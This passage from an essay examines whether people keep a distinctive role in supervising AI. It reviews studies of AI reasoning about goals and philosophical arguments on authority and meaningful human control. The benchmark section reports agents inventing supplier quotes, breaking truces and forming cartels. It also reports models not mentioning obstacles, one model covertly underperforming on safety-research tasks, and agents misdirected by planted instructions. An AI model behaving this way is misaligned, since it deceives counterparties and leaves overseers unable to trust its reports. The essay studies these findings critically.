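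In this example, "economic impact" could mean jobs, wages, productivity or the fortunes of a few companies. A user acting as a consultant can influence that choice by commenting on the research questions. The agent that needs only an approver settles those questions itself but still asks for a password, so the user controls access without helping to decide what the report is for. The scale therefore doesn't specify whether a human decides anything about purpose, and neither does a company that promises only a "human approver".

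The user need not be human either, because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever or whatever makes the initial request. A chatbot that calls on a specialised medical agent is that agent's user. They suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find that level, testers would first let the agent work alone and then add help until it succeeded. But an agent that always waits for its user would fail the first round however capable it was, so a low level could reflect either a weak agent or a cautious design.

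Feng and colleagues give several reasons for keeping people involved. They recommend the operator role for work in which mistakes have serious consequences or somebody has to be accountable, and closer involvement when the agent is unreliable or when people want to use it to learn a skill.

### Three grounds for a human share

One reason to leave a level or a type of work to people is that they are better at it. Rasmussen and Lind relied on this reason when they compared resources, as did Cummings when she left expertise to people. It is the easiest reason to test, because researchers can compare how well people and machines perform, but it no longer holds if machines catch up. The air traffic controllers worried about losing their skills, which suggests that people who delegate most of a task may not stay better at the rest.

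Another reason to leave a level to people is that they are responsible for the decision. *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (2021), a study of drone management in cities, treats the choice of goals as a question of who has the authority to make it. A company that wants fast deliveries may have to give way to urban planners who want less noise, even if the company understands drones better. The study reports that when experienced air traffic controllers discussed one scenario, they found that nobody had yet decided who would set the priorities. Better software might have suggested priorities, but someone would still have needed the authority to impose them.

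Some proposals combine these grounds without distinguishing them. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, sets out a model of military command in which AI provides speed, scale and prediction, and people provide context, judgement and accountability. Providing context and judgement takes ability, and an AI system might come to match people in both. Accountability means having to answer for an order, so an AI system would not automatically acquire it by judging better than a general.

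The remaining argument for leaving the higher levels to people is that, if those levels change more slowly, people can keep up with them even when the levels below have become too fast. People cannot correct a valve every few milliseconds, but they can decide once a year what a plant should produce. This argument does not depend on people being better than machines, so it is attractive when machines improve.

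Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, designed an air traffic system along these lines. The automation resolves conflicts between aircraft from moment to moment, while the controller sets goals and plans over a longer period. When the automation can do no more alone, it requests input from the controller in terms that suit the controller's level of work, and early enough for the answer to be useful.

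In their scenario, two aircraft will pass within five nautical miles of each other, which is too close. The automation finds that the most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right. That would take the aircraft closer to the neighbouring sector than the usual limit of 2.5 nautical miles, but a left turn would make the flight longer. The automation calculates that the neighbouring controller would probably agree to the right turn, but it has no authority to ask, so it asks its own controller. The controller does not handle every conflict because there isn't enough time. The automation consults the controller about this one mainly because it lacks that authority, and also because the controller may know something it does not.

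No such automation existed, so Nylin and colleagues scripted its decisions in a simulator. Their scenario therefore illustrates the division of work but does not test whether a controller could keep up.

### Does a purpose change slowly?

In ordinary operation, the argument from slower change seems right. A machine can use a purpose very often without changing it. The laundry in the earlier example may need water at 40 °C for years, while the thermostat switches the heating elements on and off all day and compares the temperature with that target thousands of times.

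In an emergency, however, the most urgent decision can be at the top level, even if the plant's purposes have not changed. If a power station loses cooling on a freezing evening, somebody may have to decide within minutes how much warmth to give up for how much safety. Operators turn to the highest level first in such a case, and designers automate some protective actions because people would be too slow. Rasmussen and Goodstein also observed that new regulations, markets and maintenance problems can change a plant's goals or subgoals during normal operation.

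Frames can also change quickly. Lundberg and Johansson called them the most stable of the levels, though not static, since people usually build them up over a long time. Yet their analysis of one landing includes two decisions at this level. In a simulation for *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, the operator inspected the planned flights, kept cross traffic away from the delivery hubs, and then separated the remaining flights by height. The analysis assigned a different frame to each stage, and the whole episode took 3 minutes and 23 seconds.

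The two descriptions are compatible if "frame" can mean either a category a controller has learned or the choice of a category for a particular case. A controller may spend years learning to recognise a landing, a conflict or an emergency, and these categories change slowly. Deciding which one fits the aircraft on the screen may take a second. A person could therefore have plenty of time to maintain the categories but no time to check how a machine applies them.

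The same distinction applies to purposes. A company may write down once that its power station should keep homes warm without taking unreasonable risks, but someone or something still has to decide which risks are unreasonable on a particular evening. If an AI system decides this every minute, based on the weather, the demand for heat and the condition of the pumps, the purpose's practical meaning could change 480 times in an eight-hour shift while its wording stays the same. A supervisor who needed one minute to check each interpretation would have no time for anything else.

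Checking only large changes would not be enough. If the system accepted a safety margin 0.1% smaller each minute to heat a few more homes, no single step would look like a new purpose, but by the end of the shift the margin would be 38% smaller. The supervisor would still have the authority to set the purpose, but the system would have changed what that purpose meant. *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* raises a more overt version of this problem, in which a central traffic computer introduces its own goal.

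Designers can slow such changes down, for example by setting a minimum margin that the system can go below only with a supervisor's consent. In the drone study, the researchers moved the task of separating two delivery services from live operations to the planning stage. The operator could then run the simulated traffic forward, look for conflicts and correct the plan. The decision became slower because of this move, not because of its level in the hierarchy.

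A fixed interpretation also has a drawback. The air traffic controllers in the drone study discussed an ambulance helicopter that might land somewhere other than the hospital. If the designers have built the system around free flight with temporary no-fly areas, a controller may see that the helicopter needs a reserved corridor but have no way to create one. The early choice of frame, now fixed, then harms the people it was meant to help. Rules that hold a purpose constant long enough to supervise it are most likely to fail in unforeseen situations, and Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted an operator on site for those situations.

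## What AI systems now do at the levels of purpose and abstract function

An AI system could stand in for that operator only if it could reason about purposes. This involves at least four abilities, which the laundry's water tank can illustrate.

An AI system states a purpose when it reads the tank's manual and reports that the tank should supply warm water without scalding anyone. It infers an unstated purpose if it also finds a second thermostat, set to 5 °C, that the manual doesn't mention, and concludes that somebody wanted to keep the tank from freezing. It trades purposes off if a heating element fails and it decides between cooler water and less water. It would be choosing a purpose that nobody gave it if it decided that the tank should heat the greenhouse next door instead.

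A system may have one of these abilities and lack another, and most tests measure only one or two of them.

### Finding the goals in a reactor's documents

In *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026) had a language model build something close to an abstraction hierarchy. Their framework has goals at the top, followed by functions, subfunctions, components and the conditions each component must meet. As in Rasmussen's hierarchy, means-ends relations link the levels. Each link records whether the upper item needs everything beneath it or just one of several alternatives.

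The researchers applied it to the low-pressure coolant injection system of Millstone Unit 1, a now-closed boiling water reactor. After a loss of coolant, this system pumps water into the reactor vessel to protect the fuel. They split a safety analysis of the plant into short passages. Their program then worked down the hierarchy one level at a time. At each level it retrieved the ten most relevant passages, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used them to fill in a fixed template.

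In five runs, GPT-4o found every goal, function and subfunction in the reference model and invented none. It missed about one to three components and two to six success conditions per run. Between subfunctions and components, it correctly judged whether all the items or only one was necessary in 89% to 96% of cases. Mistakes in this judgment can distort estimates of how often a function is available. If two pumps each work 90% of the time and fail independently, a function is available 99% of the time if it needs only one of them and 81% if it needs both.

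Marandi and colleagues write that experts often need several months to build such a model of a complex system, and that their method takes days, though experts should still check the result. The perfect scores at the top level are weaker evidence than they seem, because the documents explained what the injection system was for, GPT-4o's template included an instruction to look for goals, and there were fewer goals to miss than components. The framework goes directly from goals to functions, so it has no level corresponding to abstract function.

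The AI agent in *little m* (2026) does work at that level. From an engineer's description of what a plant should achieve and a diagram of the process, it writes an optimisation model,

M = (V, F, C),

where V contains the variables the plant can change, F is the objective, such as the lowest energy cost, and C contains the constraints, including mass and energy balances and safety limits. The balances belong to the older sense of abstract function, and the objective expresses priorities, the newer sense.

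For the tank with four working elements, V would contain the flow w and the temperature T, and one constraint would be 4.18 × w × (T − 10) ≤ 502. An agent could get this balance right and still write a bad objective. If the objective minimised energy cost and left out the laundry's demand for warm water, the best solution would be to switch off the heaters. Solving the model would show the error at once, but the agent in *little m* does not run its models in a solver or check how they would perform in a working plant.

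Language models did less well when they had to analyse a system's safety by themselves. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to apply two established methods. One of them, Leveson's STPA, starts from the losses people want to avoid and works down to the control actions that could cause them. Both models produced analyses with weaknesses, although ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions more closely. GPT-4o may have done better in the reactor study partly because the template and the retrieved passages left it much less to decide. The tasks also differed, since a document may state a system's goals without listing everything that could prevent the system from meeting them.

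Moving up a level also means deciding which details to leave out. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) gives language models a detailed planning problem and a purpose in ordinary language, and has them write a simpler problem that serves the purpose. A person supplies the purpose, and the model has to work out which details are relevant to it. A delivery robot's gripper, for example, is relevant to which parcels the robot can carry but not to which streets it should take.

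### Plants, railways and airspace

Designers of AI for industrial control also tend to let people supply the purpose. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a modular production system in which the user decides what to make. A manager agent turns the user's request into a sequence of machine skills, and operator agents turn each skill into commands for transport robots and robot arms.

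*Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter division of work for power grids, railways and air traffic control. People would define strategies and set priorities, and many small AI agents would each do a job that people can easily understand. For example, an agent could find the trains that a blocked line will affect in a certain period, but choosing the best way to reroute them would be unsuitable for such an agent because it combines several actions and trade-offs. Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested this arrangement. They leave trade-offs to people to keep them active and the system understandable, so the proposal is not evidence that AI handles trade-offs badly.

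*From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) applies the hierarchy to AI agents themselves. Functional purpose becomes the user's intent, abstract function the agent's plans and causal models, generalized function its software tools, and physical form its data flows and code. A display with these levels could help a supervisor notice when an agent's subgoals have drifted from the request. But the display would describe the agent's activity, whereas Rasmussen's hierarchy describes the system the agent acts on. Someone supervising an agent that runs the water tank would want to see both its plan to reduce the flow and the heat balance that makes the plan sensible.

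Simões-Marques also repeats the view that language models merely predict text and do not reason. This view is hard to reconcile with what the models have since done in mathematics.

### Working out what a design is for

Engineers often have to recognise a purpose that nobody wrote down. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (2025), Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues asked four language models twenty questions about products, describing the products' functions but leaving out the designers' intentions. They asked each question several times and counted only the worst answer, scoring it 0 if it was wrong, 0.5 if it was worthy of a junior engineer, and 1 if it was worthy of a senior engineer.

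GPT-4o, the strongest model overall, averaged 0.63 on identifying a product's purpose. The other three models scored between 0.38 and 0.63. GPT-4o did better at explaining the reasons for a design choice and at judging whether a system suited a particular use, scoring 0.88 on each. On trade-offs such as cost against performance, it scored 0.63 and the others scored between 0.25 and 0.50.

Its worst result was 0.38, on recognising absurd designs, such as ones with motors far too powerful for the job. A model that readily explains an oversized motor but seldom objects to it is treating every feature of the design as intended. Similarly, Heesch and colleagues noticed that the models tended to expand the use case until they could answer yes, rather than answer no.

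The test was small, the scoring was harsh, and no engineers answered the same questions for comparison. All four models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to AI in late 2026. The questions are public, so someone could test current models on them.

A design may fit more than one purpose, and even an excellent score would not remove this difficulty. The 5 °C thermostat could protect the tank from frost or be left over from a previous owner who stored something else in it, so an engineer would ask someone which explanation is right.

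### Running a business on one instruction

Some of the longest tests give an agent a single purpose and leave the strategy to it. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put language models in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Its instructions explained the rules of the business and told it to maximise net assets, defined as cash plus the cost of unexpired stock, but suggested no strategy. Orders took three days to arrive, refilling a machine cost 35 yuan per visit, and the agent had to learn from its sales what customers wanted.

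For comparison, an ordinary program ran the same machines by fixed inventory rules. One of them, which dates from 1951, balances missed sales against unsold goods. If a missed sale costs a and an unsold item costs b, the program stocks enough to meet demand with probability

a / (a + b).

If a missed sale costs a shop 3 yuan and an unsold item costs it 1, the shop should have enough stock to meet demand on 75% of occasions. A formula can resolve this trade-off because both costs are in yuan.

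Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,350 yuan, compared with 210,970 for the fixed-rule program. The other four models averaged between 91,520 and 148,430 yuan. Every run made money. Shi and colleagues did not test the strongest models then available, such as GPT-6 Astra.

The weaker agents often handled one side of a trade-off well at the expense of the other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted just 0.16% of its stock, but a quarter of its machines were empty on an average day. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wasted 1.85% and seldom let a machine run out. Sonnet probably lost far more in sales than it saved in waste. GPT-6.1 Sol won, but its prices were further from the best available than any other agent's, which cost it an estimated 30 yuan per machine per day.

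Many of the mistakes were basic. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for a month, although 2,158 were already in the warehouse. DeepSeek paid 35 yuan to put four items into a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since a visit the day before. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to distribute stock it did not have, corrected the plan, and made the same mistake five days later. These agents had the purpose of the business right, but failed to turn it into sensible orders and visits.

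The best-known tests of this kind come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent ran one simulated vending machine, and even the top models sold nothing in some runs. The human baseline was a single person who played for five hours. *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led its leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. The developers of both models have since released newer ones.

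Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' own estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. The estimate is useful even if no one has earned that much, but people who know how a simulation works can see opportunities that a newcomer would miss. It is therefore a more reliable guide to how much profit remained available than to how an ordinary shopkeeper would do.

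### When profit conflicts with honesty

The vending tests also show how agents treat purposes that do not count towards the score. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

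Opus 5 could therefore detect the conflict between profit and the law. It chose profit, which Andon Labs had asked for and the score rewarded. A shop owner who tells an employee to "make as much money as you can" normally expects the employee to understand that this means legally. The agent either did not infer this limit or did not act on it.

Better business results and better conduct do not reliably go together. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this Claude model joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors, and that the company found no cases of the deception they had practised. Opus 4.8 also earned less. Fable 5, a later model, lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs in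 other simulations.

These comparisons do not prove that honesty caused the lower earnings, since the models differ in many other ways. An agent in a simulation may also think it is playing a game and see breaking a truce as a clever move. The same agent might behave better or worse if it believed that a real shopkeeper would lose money.

### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let agents run real shops. In a trial connected with their Project Vend, one agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* had talked the agent into giving away its stock. Unlike in a simulation, where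 the shopkeeper's purpose stays as instructed, the customers here were actively trying to replace it with their own.

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona the lease of a café in Stockholm, a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports strong business in the first two weeks. That is a short time for a café, and some customers may have come out of curiosity about an AI manager.

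Andon Market, the company's shop in San Francisco, has done worse. A visitor in September found no customers and nothing useful for sale, and the shop was losing money fast. The previous month, its AI manager had decided to dismiss a human employee. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose except to advertise the startup behind it. If that is right, the shop could be serving its owner's purpose fairly well while losing money, and its accounts are a poor measure of the manager's judgement.

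### A diagnosis, a research programme and a proof

AI systems have done better on some expert tasks where the goal was clear from the start. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated patients. Both asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians, who had reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36%. For more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

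In 2014, Cummings left this kind of uncertain work to human expertise. MAI-DxO had to choose its own line of inquiry, which means setting subgoals. But each case had a correct diagnosis, so the purpose was not in dispute. The study did not test whether an AI system can help a patient decide if a faster cure is worth worse side effects.

AI systems also direct a growing share of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a project ranges from choosing the next experiment to questioning why the company wants the result. Still, an agent that leads a project must decide what to try next without a person specifying every step.

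In November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, and "linear-time" means that the work grows in proportion to the network's size. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quoted the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying those ideas.

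Here the division of work was closer to a machine having the ideas and people checking them, the reverse of what most proposals would lead one to expect. People still contributed something at the top of the hierarchy, because the field had decided long before that the problem was worth solving.

### Misread aims and unmentioned obstacles

A capable agent can still pursue the wrong aim. Simões-Marques describes agents that find a malicious instruction in a document or on a website and mistake it for a legitimate step towards the user's goal. The *Wall Street Journal* reporters misdirected an agent in a similar way through conversation, without any technical skill.

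An agent may also understand the aim but not report that it failed to achieve it. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published by OpenAI the same month, reports that one of the company's models did worse work when the task was framed as safety research and did not disclose this.

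This kind of silence is a particular problem for someone who supervises at the level of purpose. If the tank's operator knows that one element has failed, the laundry can choose between cooler water and less of it. If an agent supplies water at 34 °C and reports that all is well, it has made that choice without the laundry knowing there was one to make.

### Choosing a purpose that nobody gave

People gave each of these agents its purpose. Andon Labs wanted a profit, Microsoft wanted correct diagnoses, and mathematicians wanted a faster algorithm. The agents chose subgoals, sometimes very freely. Fable 5 came up with its own plan to control a competitor's supplies, but as a means of making money. Sheridan and Hennessy had reserved setting subgoals for the human supervisor, and AI agents now do a good deal of it.

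An agent could easily propose a new purpose for a café or a power station, but scoring the proposal is harder. A researcher who scores it by profit, lives saved or residents' approval has already given the agent a purpose, so the test measures how well the agent infers that purpose or handles trade-offs. Researchers could instead give an agent resources without instructions and observe what it does, but this would show what it tends to choose, not whether it chose well.

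| Ability | Evidence | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| **Stating a purpose** | GPT-4o found every goal and function of a reactor safety system in five runs by Marandi and colleagues. The agent in *little m* turns stated goals into objectives and balances. | Documents that are silent or contradictory about goals; whether the resulting objectives lead to good decisions in a working plant |
| **Inferring an unstated purpose** | Four older models scored 0.38 to 0.63 on product purpose in the test by Heesch and colleagues. Opus 5 did not act on the unstated condition that profit should be legal. | Current models on the same questions; engineers on the same questions; whether an agent asks when a design fits several purposes |
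| **Trading purposes off** | With everything measured in money, one of five models beat fixed rules in the test by Shi and colleagues. Several Claude models put profit before honesty in simulations. | Trade-offs with no common measure, such as warmth against safety in a real plant; conduct when real people bear the cost |
| **Choosing a purpose nobody gave** | Agents set their own subgoals in shops, diagnosis and research, but always in the service of a purpose that people had supplied. | The ability itself, for which there is no agreed standard of success |

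## Whether people need a level of their own

Suppose AI systems improve until they reason about purposes as well as any supervisor does. Someone could then argue that human supervisors have nothing distinctive left to do:

1. People's distinctive part in supervision is reasoning about functional purpose and abstract function.
2. AI systems reason about these too, and faster.
3. A part is distinctive only if people do it better than machines.

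It would follow that people have no distinctive part in supervision.

The argument needs the premise that AI systems reason about purposes at least as well as people, because if they reasoned faster but worse, people would still have something they do better. Nobody has established this premise yet, since the tests so far leave out trade-offs between things that have no common measure. But AI systems are improving quickly, and a case for human supervision is weak if it would fail once a better model is released. It is more useful to assume the premise is true and check whether the conclusion follows.

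### Operators rarely choose their own purposes

The abstraction hierarchy describes the plant and does not rank those who run it. It therefore does not support the argument's assumption that operators occupy the top of the hierarchy and machines work below them. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) explains that analysts do not assume the actors are human even when they go on to describe the activity the plant needs.

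An operator's purposes also come mostly from other people. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew a second hierarchy, of people and organisations. Government is at the top, followed by regulators and associations, the company, its management, the staff, and finally the hazardous work itself. Legislators want safety, employment and a healthy trade balance, and they use the law to rank these goals where they conflict. Regulators, industry associations and unions turn the law into rules for particular kinds of workplace, and each company interprets the rules for its own equipment.

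By the time the shift supervisor at the city's power station starts work, the regulator has set the limit on radioactive releases and the owners have decided how much heat to sell. If reasoning about purpose means choosing what the station is for, that was never the supervisor's role, so she can't lose it to a machine or claim that it sets her apart from one.

In Rasmussen's account, however, the supervisor keeps some say over purpose. Goals near the top are general and can be met in more ways at each level down, so somebody at each level has to interpret them for local conditions. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed safety rules, by which time the technology had changed. So they came to rely more on a "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously harm people, but lets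 them choose how. A supervisor working under such a rule is given safety as a purpose, but she decides much of what it means on a particular night.

These local interpretations can combine badly. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Different people were responsible for the ship's design, the harbours, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the crew's work, and each tried to keep costs down. Extra equipment and overloaded lorries made the ship less stable, while time pressure and a change of port affected how the crew docked. None of these people could easily see how their decisions combined.

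Rasmussen also analysed a lorry accident that spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. He drew up separate means-ends hierarchies for the regional planner and the person scheduling the transport, each with goals and priorities at the top and physical arrangements at the bottom. Both people reasoned about purposes, but different ones. Because each hierarchy has its own top level, an AI system could take over all of the scheduler's reasoning, including the reasoning about purposes, without taking over the planner's.

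### When a purpose contains no answer

Reasoning well about a question requires that it have a correct answer. The heat balance of the laundry's tank has one, and a machine can find it. "Keep the homes warm without unreasonable risk" may not have one, because the people who wrote it never decided how much extra danger they would accept to keep a given number of flats from going cold. An AI system can propose a trade-off between warmth and safety, but it can't discover one that nobody has chosen.

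People can also disagree about purposes. Suppose the power station has enough waste heat for only one of three uses: homes, greenhouses or a salmon farm. Three equal groups of citizens rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | Homes | Greenhouses | Salmon |
| **Group B** | Greenhouses | Salmon | Homes |
| **Group C** | Salmon | Homes | Greenhouses |

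Two of the three groups prefer homes to greenhouses, two prefer greenhouses to salmon, and two prefer salmon to homes. Whichever use the station chooses, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. A machine with perfect data on every citizen's wishes could detect the cycle, but could not determine from it what "the citizens" want.

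None of this makes people better at the task. If there is no right answer for the machine to find, the supervisor can't find one either. A gap or dispute of this kind calls for a decision that others will accept as settling the matter, and people might accept one from someone who reasons no better than they do.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same situation and receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences. The person acts on those preferences, while the machine starts with only a probability for each set of preferences the person might have. It learns from what the person says and does, so it can often infer a purpose that nobody has stated.

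Russell and his colleagues used a simple game of this kind to work out when a machine should let a person switch it off. Let U be the value to the person of something the machine is thinking of doing. If the machine goes ahead, it can expect E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it asks first, and the person agrees only when U is positive, it can expect E[max(U, 0)]. Asking is never worse than the other two options:

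E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the station's AI system is considering turning down the heating in one district to restore a safety margin. It estimates a 60% chance that the residents would want this, with a value to them of 10, and a 40% chance that they would not, with a value of −20. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Asking a representative who knows the residents' wishes is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the system would then turn down the heating only if they wanted it, so it should ask.

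After some years of learning, the machine estimates a 99% probability that the residents would want it. Going ahead is now worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7, and asking is worth 9.9. The advantage of asking has shrunk to 0.2, and the loss from a short delay could easily exceed that. If the representative also gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, asking is worth only about 9.4, so going ahead is better.

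In an assistance game, the purpose still comes from the residents however capable the machine becomes, because the payoff is theirs. But the machine has reason to consult someone only while it is uncertain about the payoff and that person knows more about it. The game also requires that people already have preferences and that there is a single payoff. In the waste heat case, someone would first have to decide how to combine the wishes of the three groups, and the machine can't learn that rule by observing them more closely.

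### Being better and being in charge

People can have a distinctive part in a task without being better at it than a machine, because the two together may do better than either alone. For example, an AI system might make the right decision in 95 cases out of 100, while a supervisor working alone would get 80 right. If she checks the system's decisions, corrects two of its five errors and wrongly overrules it once, together they get 96 right. If she wrongly overrules it five times, they get only 92, which is worse than the system alone.

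In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat synergy, where people and AI together outperform either alone, as the most demanding form of oversight. In two simpler forms, a person detects the machine's errors or takes over when it fails. All three require some skill, but the person doesn't have to be more skilled than the machine in general.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* predicts that people and machines will share more tasks as their abilities come to overlap. In its example, a machine plans the fastest route for an ambulance. A dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and suggests a detour, but the driver reaches the blockage, sees a way round it across a golf course, and takes that instead. The machine calculates new directions from there. The driver is no better than the machine at planning routes but can see the golf course.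 The paper also claims that people will always perceive or know some things that machines cannot, but this is an expectation rather than a finding. It could be wrong in a plant where all the sensors feed the machine and the supervisor sees only a screen.

Authority raises a different difficulty, because people often have the right to decide even when they are not the best judge. A patient may refuse an operation that the surgeon understands far better, because the decision concerns the patient's own body.

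A defender of the machine can reply that skill does matter to authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that one party normally has legitimate authority over another if following its directives would help the other act on the reasons that already apply to them better than deciding for themselves would. If the machine's decisions would keep residents safer and warmer than the supervisor's, the defender can fairly ask why she should have the last word.

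This reply works better against supervisors than against patients. The patient is deciding about her own life, while the supervisor is deciding about other people's homes and has the right to do so only because the company and the regulator gave it to her, partly because of her training. They could give it to someone else, or to a machine. A supervisor's authority is therefore less secure than that of the people the plant serves, although both can keep their authority when someone else reasons better, as long as nobody withdraws it.

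Deferring to a better judge can also be a sensible use of authority. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe how pilots in a split-second emergency follow the collision avoidance system's advice by default. A pilot can still override the system, for instance if the pilot of the other aircraft has obviously ignored its advice. A pilot who defers remains responsible for having used judgement before the flight to make sure, personally or through others, that the system would allow a safe response.

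Supervisors must be able to exercise a real check on the machine. Gaube and colleagues note that a person can intervene only if she understands enough to see when it is necessary and has enough control to act. They warn that bad arrangements can leave people responsible for preventing harm but with no means of doing it. If a supervisor approves whatever the machine recommends because she can't follow its reasons, her authority is a formality. The station would run exactly the same without her, except that there would be nobody to blame. Whether supervisors can keep enough understanding is partly a question of evidence, but their need for it is a matter of logic, because nobody can use a right to object without some idea of what would be objectionable.

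### A hospital and a release limit

A storm cuts the city off from the national grid, leaving the nuclear station as its only source of electricity. The hospital's emergency generators have failed. One of the station's filters is damaged, so running through the night would release 130 units of radioactive gas, above the legal limit of 100. Shutting down would keep the release below the limit but cut the power to the hospital's ventilators.

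The station's AI system estimates that the extra 30 units would cause 0.001 deaths among people living downwind and that a shutdown would cause two deaths at the hospital, so it recommends keeping the station running. Suppose these estimates are as good as anyone could make, and experts who check them later agree.

The supervisor contributes nothing by repeating the calculation, but only the regulator has the authority to act on it by raising the limit. If the regulator's duty officer can answer the telephone within ten minutes and the ventilators have an hour of battery power, the supervisor should call, even though the officer knows less about the station than she or the machine does.

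Now suppose the telephones are down. Many people would think the supervisor should break the limit and explain herself afterwards. An inquiry could excuse or punish her, and the regulator could change the rule. If the machine had acted alone, the inquiry could examine its reasons too, and might find them clearer than hers. But someone would still have to answer for the decision, and it would need to be clear in advance who that was.

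Rasmussen's 1997 paper gives a reason for caution about letting the machine exceed the limit whenever its estimates favour doing so, even though that would be simpler. He argued that pressure to save money and effort makes everyday work drift towards the boundary of what is safe. In a plant with several layers of protection, breaching one usually has no visible effect, so the drift can continue unnoticed. A limit gives little protection against this drift if the person or machine running the plant may recalculate it every night. The people downwind also have a complaint that the figure of 0.001 deaths does not capture. The regulator had assured them that the station would stay below 100 units, and nobody has asked them whether it may reach 130.

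The legislators could deal with much of this by writing an exception in advance, which might allow the station to release up to 150 units if a shutdown would probably kill someone and the regulator is out of reach. The machine could then act lawfully without waiting for the supervisor. Even this case therefore does not require a person in the control room, as long as people with the authority to relax the limit have done so and the people at risk had some say in it.

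### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to develop one that would also apply to civilian machines. They argued that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who only presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

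Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted two conditions, both of which a system must satisfy, from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is also their own.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, in situations that have not arisen as well as in those that have. Suppose the station's AI system always supplies the hospital first, but only because the hospital pays the highest price. The system fails the condition because it responds to price and not to the patients' needs. It behaves as the citizens would wish only until the hospital falls behind with its bills.

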